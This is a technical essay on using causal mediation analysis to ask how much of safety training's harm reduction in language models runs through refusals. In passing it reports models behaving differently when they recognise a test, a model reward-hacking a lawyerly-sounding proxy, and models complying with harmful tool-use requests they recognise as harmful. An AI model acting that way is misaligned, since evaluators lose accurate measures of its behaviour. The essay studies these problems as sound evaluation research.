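An analyst who ignores the weights sees an average harm of 0.15 in treated runs with a 70% refusal rate, the same as in the untreated model. Pearl's formula then gives a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of −6.5 points. But a strong run that refused only 70% of requests would still write milder answers, so its harm would be 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. If all treated runs refused at the untreated rate, their average harm would therefore be (0.15 + 0.06)/2 = 0.105. The true direct effect is −4.5 points and the true indirect effect is −2.0, so refusals account for 31% of the fall in harm.

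The obvious repair is to adjust for the weights by comparing runs that have the same weights but different refusal rates. No such runs exist:

| Treated runs | Average harm at 70% refusals | Average harm at 90% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.15 | no such runs |
| Strong | no such runs (0.06 if there were any) | 0.02 |

If W stands for the weights and m(W) for the refusal rate they produce on a fixed set of prompts, then

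P(M = m | A = a, W = w) = 1 if m = m(w), and 0 otherwise.

Positivity requires every refusal rate under comparison to have a probability above zero. Sampling noise in the test changes the measured rate but not the model's true rate. Where there are no data for a refusal rate, a regression could estimate outcomes only by extrapolating.

Omitting the weights confounds the comparison, but adjusting for all of them leaves no variation in refusals to compare. A compromise is to adjust for a summary of the weights, such as a capability score and a measure of how vague the answers are. For this to work, the summary has to capture every feature of the weights that affects both refusals and harm, and refusals still have to vary among runs with the same summary. That variation would have to come from some part of the weights that affects harm only through refusals. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee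 that such a part exists.

Researchers who study the effects of text have the same problem. To estimate how politeness affects a reader's response, they might adjust for the full text of each message, because it contains everything else that could matter. But the text also determines whether the message is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1, as *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off in adjusting for embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, since a rich embedding predicts the treatment perfectly and a poor one leaves some confounding.

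Their remedy is to measure how strongly each text expresses the feature of interest, remove the part of the embedding that this measurement predicts, and adjust for the rest. In simulations built partly from real texts, this consistently worked better than adjusting for the whole embedding. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) also removes treatment information before adjusting, for instance by deleting the words that express the treatment. This method assumes that the edited text contains no further direct information about the treatment.

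I would not expect these methods to rescue a comparison of checkpoints.

These methods rely on the confounder itself overlapping between the groups. In the example, the confounder is whether a run was strong or weak, and it predicts the refusal rate perfectly. Removing everything that predicts refusals would also remove the confounder and bring back the wrong answer of 100%.

Safety training plausibly makes a model both refuse more and answer more mildly. If so, the error exaggerates the role of refusals, as it does here. But if the runs that refuse most are also the most capable and write the most harmful answers, refusals will look less protective than they are.

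An analyst can detect the problem by adding measures of capability and vagueness one at a time. With each addition, the share of the effect credited to refusals changes, and the fitted probabilities of the observed refusal rates move closer to 0 or 1. Overfitting also produces these extreme probabilities. In a simulation in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), a single hidden variable drove the treatment and overlap held by construction, but adjusting for the full text still made the estimated probabilities unstable. A simpler summary or more runs will fix overfitting, but neither helps when the weights determine the refusal rate.

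Sensitivity analysis can show how much a hidden common cause might matter. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) applies it to a trial with 219 students in Peru. The experimenters randomly assigned videos, some of which promoted iron pills, but could not randomly assign anaemia, one of the mediators between the videos and school grades. With trained models, the analyst already knows a strong common cause exists, so the results will often be discouraging. Experiments that change refusals without retraining the rest of the model are a better option.

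#### Why turns within a conversation are easier

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so an analyst can hold them fixed by comparing conversations with the same version of the model. That version may still refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another, and whether it refuses is random given the transcript so far. The comparison is therefore close to a randomised experiment on refusals, but its results apply to the finished models tested, not to the training procedure that produced them.

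Positivity still fails for many requests. Larsen found that, at temperature 1.0, 12.6% to 23.6% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across five seeds. Some of the others would vary with more seeds, since a model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time has a 59% chance of refusing it five times in a row. But none of the 15 prompts about self-harm, which are among those that matter most, had unstable labels. An analysis that relies on chance refusals will therefore mainly describe borderline requests.

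The same dilemma arises on a smaller scale when a model reasons in writing before it replies. The reasoning affects both the decision to refuse and the content of any answer, so failing to adjust for it can confound the comparison. But if the reasoning ends with a decision to refuse, adjusting for it also fixes the mediator.

### Developers act on the refusal rate

Developers look at the refusal rate at a checkpoint and then add data, stop the run or choose which checkpoint to release. Sequential ignorability would require them to make these decisions at random.

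Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes in unusual detail how a model's observed behaviour can influence training. The company doesn't train directly on its alignment audits or monitors, but it acts on their results, so they affect training indirectly. When a model refuses too much or too little, Anthropic considers it entirely reasonable to add training data that teach the correct behaviour. In one case, its models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, and staff traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets and corrected it. They also added several new reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with rewards) after seeing how Mythos Preview behaved in early internal use.

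Adjusting training in response to interim metrics is sensible engineering, but it makes the later treatment depend on earlier measurements. Suppose two runs refuse 60% and 80% of harmful requests at epoch 3. The developer adds refusal examples to the first run only, and both end with the same refusal rate and the same harm. Across many such pairs, an analysis would find no effect of the epoch 3 refusal rate on harm, even though the first run in each pair would have ended up worse without the added examples. If untreated runs need such additions more often than treated ones, the total effect shrinks as well.

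An analyst who knows what the developer added, and why, can treat the additions as part of a treatment that changes over time. The reasons are harder to establish because developers usually consider other evidence alongside the refusal rate, such as reports from people trying to break the model. If nobody records that evidence, it remains a hidden common cause of the training decisions and the eventual harm.

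After release, the loop can run through users, because refusals change what people ask and the developer may draw the next round of training data from those conversations. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the general problem, known as performativity, in which a model alters the data later used to train it.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score causes a different error. If a treated run has ten checkpoints, each with a true refusal rate of 80% and each tested on 440 fresh prompts, the standard error of each measurement is about 1.9 points, and the highest score will on average be about 2.9 points too high. If the developer picks that checkpoint but takes the last one from the untreated run, the treatment will seem to have raised refusals by about 2.9 points on average, even if it had no effect. At 45 points of harm prevented per refusal, as in the one-turn example,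 noise alone produces an estimated indirect effect of about −1.3 points.

Release thresholds can bias comparisons between runs even when recipes were assigned at random. If a company keeps only the runs that refuse at least 85% of harmful requests, the few untreated runs that qualify will be unusual. Their training data may have been cleaner by luck, which could also make their answers milder. Comparing only the runs the company kept would then understate the treatment's benefit.

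Training logs are the best place to look for these problems. Warning signs include data changes that regularly follow low refusal rates and released models that cluster just above a threshold. If a chosen checkpoint's refusal rate drops on new prompts, part of its original score was probably due to luck.

If researchers write down the rules for changing data, stopping training and choosing checkpoints before training starts, and apply them to both arms, the rules become part of the recipes and the total effect compares two complete ways of training a model. Measuring the mediator on prompts that nobody used for training decisions also removes the bias from picking the best score. Anthropic similarly holds back its main monitoring and audits as a test set, builds a simple evaluation for developing each fix, and takes the training data for the fix from a third source. It judged there was a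 low risk that Mythos Preview had overfitted its alignment evaluations. However, using separate prompts does not make the training decisions random.

### Training on a metric changes what it measures

Comparing Y(1, m) with Y(0, m) assumes that the mediator value m means the same thing in both arms. If training has changed what a refusal is, the label "refusal" covers two different events, and setting the mediator to "refuse" has no single well-defined result. This failure of consistency is most likely when the developer trains on the proxy itself.

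Training can make a measure lose its meaning. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the trained model did give an answer, it was right about as often as before, though this comparison rests on only about 35 responses.

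Sahoo and Shenk had also built a diagnostic score to detect responses that sounded lawyerly without being correct. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 on a held-out set of 84 questions. After training, nearly every response scored about 0.99 and nearly every one was wrong, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad. The score depended mostly on length, one of the features the reward encouraged. They conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it is meant to check.

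For a mediation analysis, the bunching would also violate positivity, because there are almost no trained responses with a score of, say, 0.6 to compare with untrained ones. The experiment used one model and one seed, and limited responses to 256 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). The trained responses ran up to this limit, which may have cut off the final answer line, but the diagnostic failed whether or not that happened.

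Refusals could change in a similar but less dramatic way. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that models can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Training may therefore change how often a model refuses without changing what it recognises as harmful. A model trained to produce refusals might learn to apologise and then supply some of the requested details.

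In the one-turn example, refusals rose from 60% to 90% and harm after a refusal was 0.05 in both arms. If harm after a refusal were instead 0.15 in the treated arm, average treated harm would be 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.175. At the untreated refusal rate, it would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.250. The direct effect would then be +2.0 points and the indirect effect −7.5 points. An analyst who assumed that treated refusals were as safe as untreated ones would still report −4.0 and −10.5, overstating the size of the indirect effect and getting the sign of the direct effect wrong. If training instead taught the model to steer people towards help when it refused, the same assumption would understate the benefit.

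People often attribute such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that the law covers several mechanisms and that a symptom alone doesn't identify which is at work. If the refusal rate rises while harm stays flat, refusals may have become hollow, the extra refusals may have fallen on harmless requests, or the answers may have got worse. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict when optimising a proxy will begin to damage the real goal. If they are right, analysts should check the meaning of refusals at every checkpoint they use, not just at the start of training.

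One check is to have people grade the harm in responses labelled as refusals from both arms, without knowing which arm each response came from. A difference in grades between the arms shows that the label covers different events. A sharp drop in the mediator's spread after training is another warning sign.

The labelling method can also change the findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared an AI judge with a keyword-based refusal classifier and found that the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. When the arms differ, the analyst can split refusals into finer categories, such as complete refusals and refusals that leak information, and report effects for each.

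### Many different models share one refusal rate

Even when every refusal is real, "raise the refusal rate to 70%" can describe several interventions with different effects on harm. Suppose a model refuses 60 out of 100 harmful requests and answers the rest. Twenty of the answers do a harm of 0.10 each and twenty do 0.90 each, so average harm across all 100 requests is 0.20. One training run reaches a 70% refusal rate by refusing ten of the milder requests, which lowers average harm to 0.19. Another also reaches 70%, but by refusing ten of the severe requests, which lowers average harm to 0.11.

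Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. Consistency is easiest to defend when all the ways of giving a treatment have the same result, a condition that *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) discusses under the name treatment-variation irrelevance. When the condition fails, the data can still support an average over the versions. Béal and Latouche (2020), in *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine*, derive the formula for a treatment. With a refusal rate m in its place, and k for the way in which a model reached that rate, it becomes

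E[Y(m)] = Σ_{c,k} E[Y | m, k, c] P(k | m, c) P(c).

P(k | m, c) is the share of models with refusal rate m and covariates c that reached that rate in way k. C has to include everything that affects both the way a model reached its refusal rate and the harm. If 80% of runs in the example add refusals of mild requests and 20% add refusals of severe ones, the average effect of the ten-point rise is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 points less harm. No run has that effect, and a developer whose next method targets severe requests should expect a reduction nearer 9 points.

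The same reasoning applies to any summary score. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) applies it to psychological scales, where one composite value can correspond to many specific conditions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) gives the example of mothers who start breastfeeding, some of whom continue for at least three months while others stop sooner. An estimated effect of starting has a causal meaning only in settings with the same mix of longer and shorter breastfeeding as the sample. A new safety recipe is likely to change the mix of refusals, since changing how a model refuses is often the aim.

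The bias can go in either direction, but it can easily hide the role of refusals. If the treated runs in the example reach a 70% refusal rate by refusing severe requests and the untreated runs reach it by refusing mild ones, harm still differs by 8 points. The analysis counts those 8 points as a direct effect, even though they come entirely from which requests the models refuse.

An analyst can test whether a single refusal rate is too coarse by comparing runs with nearly equal rates. If harm differs between those runs by more than sampling error, the rate is missing something, and breaking it down by topic and severity may show what. Splitting the rate by kind of request makes the intervention more specific, but with ten or twenty rates, few runs will match on all of them, and the positivity problem returns. A handful of training runs can probably support at most two or three groups based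 on severity.

Studies that pool several safety recipes need to track the treatment version separately for the outcome and the mediator. *Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data* (2026) does this for medical trials by writing the nested outcome as Y(a, k, M(a\*, p)), where k is the version of the treatment that acts on the outcome and p is the version that sets the mediator. An analyst who applies this notation to language models must state which model's refusals and which model's answers the hybrid system combines.

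If the versions of a treatment are hidden, an interval reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) produces such an interval for treatments with unrecorded versions that may be unevenly spread between the arms. The problem can also arise in randomised experiments, because units may not receive exactly the treatment they were assigned.

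### Tests differ from real use

Developers usually measure refusals in a test, but the refusals that prevent harm are the ones real users encounter, so the analysis has the wrong mediator. The analyst could correct for the gap between test and use if it were the same for both versions of a model, but there is good evidence that it varies from model to model.

Access to tools can produce a very large gap. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in settings with software tools. In one setting, the models could see the tools but had instructions to reply in conversation. In another, they had instructions to carry out the request. These are the refusal rates for four of the models:

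| Model | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

In all eight models, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points from conversation to tool use. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in conversation, but less than half as often with tools. Part of the drop may come from scoring, since an AI judge labelled the conversations, while the researchers scored the tool settings by checking whether the model called the tools each harmful task required. That difference in scoring could hardly explain why the drop varies so much between models.

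The resulting error can be large. Suppose training raises refusals from 60% to 90% in a conversational test but only from 50% to 55% when people use the model with tools, and that each refusal during tool use prevents 45 points of harm. The true indirect effect is −2.25 points. Calculating it from the 30-point rise in the test instead of the 5-point rise during tool use gives −13.5 points, which is six times too large. An analyst who divided the actual fall in harm by the rise in the test would underestimate the harm each refusal prevents, at 7.5 points instead of 45.

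How software passes a question to a model can also affect its safety score. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. A scaffold that splits a task among several copies of the model lowered the overall safety score by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, though the scoring method also changed.

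Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in 37 open models, being able to detect a test and behaving differently because of it often don't go together. A high detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a refusal rate is wrong, or show whether it is too high or too low.

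Successive versions of a model can differ in how aware they are of being tested, which can bias a before-and-after comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the treated version recognises tests more often and refuses more when it does, a test will overstate the rise in refusals.

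Comparing how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic can help reveal the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates for most of its safety data, with a jailbreak evaluation as the exception. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing refusal rates on matched requests in testing and in use is more direct because it measures the mediator itself.

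The best remedy is to measure refusals and harm in the same conversations, with the tools and surrounding software that users will have. Simulated deployment approximates these conditions for single replies. Williams and colleagues found that three measures of test awareness in their simulations were all within 2.6 times the rates in real traffic. Test data alone support conclusions only about behaviour in that test.

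## Experiments and bounds that can replace the assumptions

Much of the trouble with natural effects arises because a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, point out that we could observe Y(1, M(0)) if we could record someone's untreated mediator value, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", and then apply the treatment with the mediator held at that value. Returning people to that state is usually impossible, but starting a new chat does it for a language model that has finished training.

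*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes a crossover design. Each unit first gets a randomly assigned treatment, and the experimenter records its mediator and outcome. The unit then gets the other treatment, with the mediator forced to its earlier value. This identifies the indirect effect if consistency holds and nothing carries over from the first period. Carry-over is a serious concern when the units are people. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests reducing it by interviewing survey respondents again weeks later, which costs more. Starting a fresh chat prevents carry-over in a model, but not in the person using it.

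Forcing the mediator is harder because a developer can't easily make the treated version answer a request it refuses, although any system can replace an answer with a refusal. The experiments below work around this.

### Running both versions on the same request

In the single-measurement example, the untreated version refused 60 of 100 requests and the treated version refused those and 30 more. Sending every request to both versions would give these records:

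| | Treated version refuses | Treated version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated version refuses | 60 | 0 |
| Untreated version answers | 30 | 10 |

A drug trial can't produce such a table. Nabi and Benkeser ask what would follow if a trial could record a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic that exists before treatment and settles what the mediator will be under one of the two treatments. Let S be a marker for refusal. Suppose that requests without the marker never draw a refusal from either version, and that requests with it always draw one from the treated version. Then S equals M(1), and no request can draw a refusal from the untreated version alone. The cross-world average becomes a mixture of two ordinary ones:

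E[Y(0, M(1))] = E[Y(0, 1) | S = 1] P(S = 1) + E[Y(0, 0) | S = 0] P(S = 0).

In the example this gives 0.095, the same as before.

Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions hold in most settings. Their vaccine examples rely on idealised summaries of exposure and immunity that no trial could fully measure. A model's developer can measure the marker by running the treated version. The empty cell in the table confirms that refusals changed in only one direction.

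To estimate the mixture from ordinary trial data, Nabi and Benkeser must also assume that harm is unrelated to the marker once the treatment, the mediator and the baseline variables are known. A developer can test this assumption with paired records. The untreated version answered 40 requests, of which the treated version refuses 30. Suppose the untreated answers to those 30 have an average harm of 0.55, and the untreated answers to the other ten average 0.35. The overall average is still 0.50, so separate runs of the two versions would not reveal the difference.

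Harm under Y(0, M(1)) is now 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.080, so the indirect effect is −15.0 points and the direct effect changes sign to +0.5. The mediation formula would still give −13.5 and −1.0. The treated version's answers seemed milder (0.40 against 0.50) only because it had stopped answering the worst requests. On the ten requests that both versions answer, its answers are slightly more harmful.

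#### When refusals are partly random

The table treats each decision as a fixed property of the request. If a model refuses some requests only some of the time, the counts depend on how the developer matches the random draws. Take a request that the untreated version refuses with probability 0.6 and the treated version with probability 0.9:

| Share of paired runs | Independent draws | Matched draws |
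|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 54% | 60% |
| Only the treated version refuses | 36% | 30% |
| Only the untreated version refuses | 6% | 0% |
| Neither refuses | 4% | 10% |

Matched draws use one random number between 0 and 1 for each pair, and each version refuses if the number is below its refusal probability. Each version's refusal rate is the same in both columns, so data collected from each version separately can't show which matching is right. Giving both versions the same random seed doesn't guarantee matched draws, because the versions assign different probabilities to words and their texts soon diverge.

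Independent draws make the treated version's decision independent of the untreated version's reply, given the full text of the request. Cross-world independence therefore holds in a single-turn test, with the request as the baseline variable C. Positivity still fails for requests that always get the same decision.

### A system that adds only the refusals

Since refusals are easy to add, a developer can build a system that refuses as the treated version does and otherwise behaves like the untreated one. At each turn:

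1. The system sends the conversation so far to both versions.
2. If the treated version refuses, the user sees a refusal in the untreated version's usual wording.
3. If the treated version answers, the user sees the untreated version's reply.
4. Whatever the user saw goes into the transcript that both versions receive next.

The developer randomly assigns users to the untreated version, the treated version or this system. Harm under this system estimates Y(0, M(1)) for a single turn. The indirect effect is the system's harm minus untreated harm, and the direct effect is treated harm minus the system's harm. In the single-measurement example, the indirect effect is −13.5 points and the direct effect is −1.0 points.

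Over several turns, users react to what the system shows them, and the treated version determines whether their new messages are refused. The system therefore estimates a path-specific effect, for the decomposition order that changes refusals first. In the two-turn example, it would give the −5.9 and +4.2 points found earlier for that order.

The wording in step 2 matters. If the system showed the treated version's own refusals, which lead more users to reword their requests, harm would be 0.200 instead of 0.159. The harm caused by the wording of those refusals would then count as an effect of refusing.

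#### Requests that only the untreated version refuses

Step 3 of the design shows the user a refusal when the treated version would answer but the untreated version refuses, even though Y(0, M(1)) requires an untreated answer. The system therefore refuses more often than the treated version does.

With independent draws, 6% of runs in the example fall into this gap. The system refuses 96% of requests instead of 90%, and average harm is 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.068, so the estimated indirect effect is −16.2 points instead of −13.5. If the developer knows nothing about the missing answers, the harm from those answers could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Harm under Y(0, M(1)) then lies between 0.065 and 0.125, and the indirect effect lies between −16.5 and −10.5 points.

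One repair is to keep sampling the untreated version until it answers. If the draws are independent and the untreated version sometimes answers the request, this brings the estimate back to −13.5 points. For requests the untreated version always refuses, the developer has to report the interval or restrict the claim to other requests.

A useful check is to put the untreated version in both roles. If that version refuses each request with probability 0.6 and the system doesn't resample, the refusal rate will be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, even though the model hasn't changed. With resampling, the rate should return to 60%, and harm should match the ordinary untreated arm. Any remaining difference comes from the experimental setup, perhaps because users notice a delay. This check can't detect whether the treated version decides differently when it reads a transcript that another model wrote.

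#### Why randomly assigned refusals are not enough

Assigning refusals by coin toss under each version would be simpler. Imai and colleagues analyse this as a parallel design, in which one group gets only a random treatment and another also gets a random mediator value. The design can identify the indirect effect if treatment and mediator don't interact for any unit. Their formula for this effect subtracts the average controlled direct effect from the total effect.

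Refusals violate that condition. In the single-measurement example, the two controlled direct effects are zero and −10 points. With a fair coin their average is −5, so the formula gives an indirect effect of −14.5 + 5 = −9.5 points. That matches neither −10.5 nor −13.5, and a biased coin would give a different number. The formula can be wrong even when the interaction averages zero. Imai and colleagues construct such a population, in which the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 and the true effect is 1.

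### Separate training arms

The refusals-only system tests finished models. A claim about a training method needs separate training runs, and the developer can try to split the training recipe into parts. Robins and Richardson discuss an example of Pearl's in which cigarettes are the treatment, high blood pressure is the mediator and heart attacks are the outcome. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure. Ordinary smokers always get both, but a nicotine-free cigarette would deliver only the other toxins, and the rate of heart attacks among its smokers would equal E[Y(1, M(0))].

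A safety recipe could have a similar division, with four arms that start from the same model:

- neither part, only the alternative recipe
- refusal training alone, which teaches the model when to refuse but keeps its answers as they were
- content training alone, which teaches milder answers on requests that the model already answers and includes no refusals
- both parts

If each part did only its own job, average harm in the single-measurement example would be 0.230, 0.095, 0.190 and 0.085. The four averages give the direct and indirect effects in both orders, and also the interaction:

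0.085 − 0.095 − 0.190 + 0.230 = +0.030.

The two decompositions in the example differed by these same 3 points. In practical terms, each part prevents less harm when the other is already in place.

Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) note in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that a four-arm trial can in principle verify the assumptions behind separable effects. The content-only arm should refuse the same requests, and as often, as the arm with neither part. For the same request, answers from the refusal-only arm should be as harmful as those from the arm with neither part. The arm with both parts should behave like the original recipe, since otherwise the trial has tested a different intervention.

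Leakage is likely because both parts change the same weights. Suppose content training also raises refusals from 60% to 65%. Average harm in that arm becomes 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.1725, and the apparent direct effect is −5.75 percentage points instead of −4.0. The four averages still correctly measure the effects of the training parts, so a developer can rely on them when choosing which parts to use, but they no longer separate the effect through refusals from the direct effect.

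With repeated measurement, the developer also has to decide which part of the intervention causes changes in users' messages or in general capability. Breum and colleagues distinguish cases in which such a variable is affected by the part that changes the mediator, by the part that changes the outcome directly, or by a third part. The wording of refusals could be a third part. Training with and without it would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how the model refuses, but would require eight arms, one for each combination of the three parts.

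The number of runs is the main obstacle. If harm varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the pessimistic figure from Fraser and colleagues' results, five runs per arm give a standard error of 2.5 points for a difference between two arms and 3.6 for the interaction. A 3-point interaction could then be detected only by luck. Reducing its standard error to 1 point would take 64 runs per arm, so most developers should probably run the refusals-only system first.

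### Why mediation inside a network is easier

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks can follow Pearl's definition much more closely. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to find the components of GPT-2 and other language models that carry gender bias. The treatment was an edit to a sentence, and the mediators were individual neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between words).

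For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept the original sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes in the edited sentence. To measure the direct effect, they edited the sentence but held the neuron at its original value. Both combinations can be computed directly for the same prompt, so neither result has to be inferred from other prompts.

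The direct and indirect effects are both measured against the unedited sentence, so they need not add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that the sum was close to the total, which surprised them because the network isn't linear.

The refusal rate at epoch 4 of a training run has no such location, and the developer can't change it without also changing the answers and all later training. A filter in front of each checkpoint would set the refusal rate that users see, but it wouldn't affect training, so the experiment would miss any effect of early refusals on what the model learns next. No experiment described here sets a whole trajectory of refusals during training without changing anything else, and separate training arms are the nearest substitute.

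Even inside a network, a layer with a large indirect effect isn't necessarily a good place to intervene. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* compared the indirect effects of six layers in one model with how much bias an intervention on each layer removed. The correlation was only 0.33. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation well, but intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely changed bias.

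### Bounds without cross-world independence

If none of these experiments is possible, the analyst can drop an assumption and report the range of effects that the data still allow. The simplest version treats harm as an event that happens or doesn't, so that average harm is a probability. (The same limits hold for graded harm between 0 and 1.) The missing average then has two parts:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = P(Y(1, 1) = 1 and M(0) = 1) + P(Y(1, 0) = 1 and M(0) = 0).

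Separate runs of the two versions reveal the probability of each event but not how often the events coincide. Fréchet's inequality limits this. Two events with probabilities p and q occur together with a probability of at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and q. In the single-measurement example, the upper limit is

min(0.05, 0.60) + min(0.40, 0.40) = 0.45,

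and the lower limit is

max(0, 0.05 + 0.60 − 1) + max(0, 0.40 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.

Subtracting the untreated harm of 0.230 gives bounds of −23 and +22 points on the natural direct effect. At the upper bound, the treated version would give harmful answers to exactly the requests that the untreated version answers.

These bounds still assume that refusals and harm have no unrecorded common cause. Breum and colleagues also give bounds that assume only that treatment is randomised, and these match earlier work by Arvid Sjölander. Paired records show the treated version's refusals on the 60 requests that both versions refuse and its answers to the ten that both answer. The refusals contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the answers contribute 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The treated version's answers to the other 30 requests are missing, and their average harm could be anything from 0 to 1, so E[Y(1, M(0))] lies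 between 0.07 and 0.37.

| What the analyst relies on | Direct effect, in points | Indirect effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised treatment only | −23.0 to +31.5 | −46.0 to +8.5 |
| Also no unrecorded common cause of refusals and harm | −23.0 to +22.0 | −36.5 to +8.5 |
| Paired records, with no request that only the untreated version refuses | −16.0 to +14.0 | −28.5 to +1.5 |
| All four assumptions for natural effects | −4.0 | −10.5 |

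The interval from paired records is 30 points wide because the versions differ on 30% of requests. It is narrower than the two above it and doesn't require the assumption about common causes, but it still includes zero for both effects. Imai and colleagues proved that, with a randomised treatment alone and yes-or-no measures, the interval for the indirect effect always includes zero.

An outside limit on harm can narrow the range further. If experts could defend the claim that treated answers to the 30 missing requests would average at most 0.60 in harm, the upper limit for the direct effect would fall from +14 to +2 points. The other order of decomposition needs no interval here, because its missing average comes from the refusals-only system.

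#### Bounds over several measurements

Bounds get wider as measurements accumulate. In the two-turn example, there are four sequences of refusals and answers, and each can contribute at most the smaller of its untreated frequency and its average harm under treatment:

min(0.27, 0.28) + min(0.23, 0.05) + min(0.29, 0.44) + min(0.21, 0.05) = 0.66.

The lower limit is again zero. With untreated harm of 0.218, the natural direct effect lies between −21.8 and +44.2 points, while the total effect is −1.8. Over ten turns, the interval would probably cover nearly every possible value.

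Breum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own application, a reanalysis of 530 infants from a trial in which eating peanuts reduced the risk of peanut allergy at age five from 13.7% to 1.9%. The mediator was a ratio of antibodies in the blood, measured at 30 and 60 months. They estimated that the direct effect of avoiding peanuts was to increase the risk by 4.5 percentage points. Dropping only the assumption of cross-world independence gave a range from 0 to 27.7 points, and assuming only randomisation gave −5.1 to 94.9. The first range supports the modest conclusion that the direct effect was not protective, but the second supports almost no conclusion because it includes both protective and harmful effects.

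They recommend reporting three results for a natural direct effect: the estimate under all the assumptions, the bounds without cross-world independence, and the bounds that also allow for unrecorded confounding. The bounds also have sampling error. Resampling the data, the usual way to measure this error, can work badly in small samples or when two terms inside a minimum or maximum are nearly equal. The example has the second problem, since it compares 0.40 with 0.40.

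Monthly deployment data may not show whether a change in refusals came before or after the rollout. *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (Ghassami, 2026) proposes averaging the treatment's effect at each mediator value over the mediator's distribution in both arms combined. This average is the total effect if refusals came first, and a type of interventional direct effect if they came afterwards. With equal arms in the single-measurement example, 75% of all requests are refused, so the average is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−10) = −2.5 points. Under Ghassami's bound, the natural direct effect can differ from this average by at most the range of the treatment's effect, 10 points, times the gap between the two arms' refusal distributions, 0.15. The limit is therefore 1.5 points, which is exactly how far the example's natural direct effect of −4.0 is from the average. The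 bound still needs the four assumptions, including cross-world independence, so it can't protect against a hidden confounder.

### Sensitivity to an unrecorded confounder

Bounds allow for the worst possible confounder. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, which is often more informative.

In the single-measurement example, the doubtful step is to assume that the treated version's answers would have been equally harmful on the 30 requests that it refuses and on the ten that it answers. Let δ be the difference, so that the missing answers have an average harm of 0.40 + δ. Then

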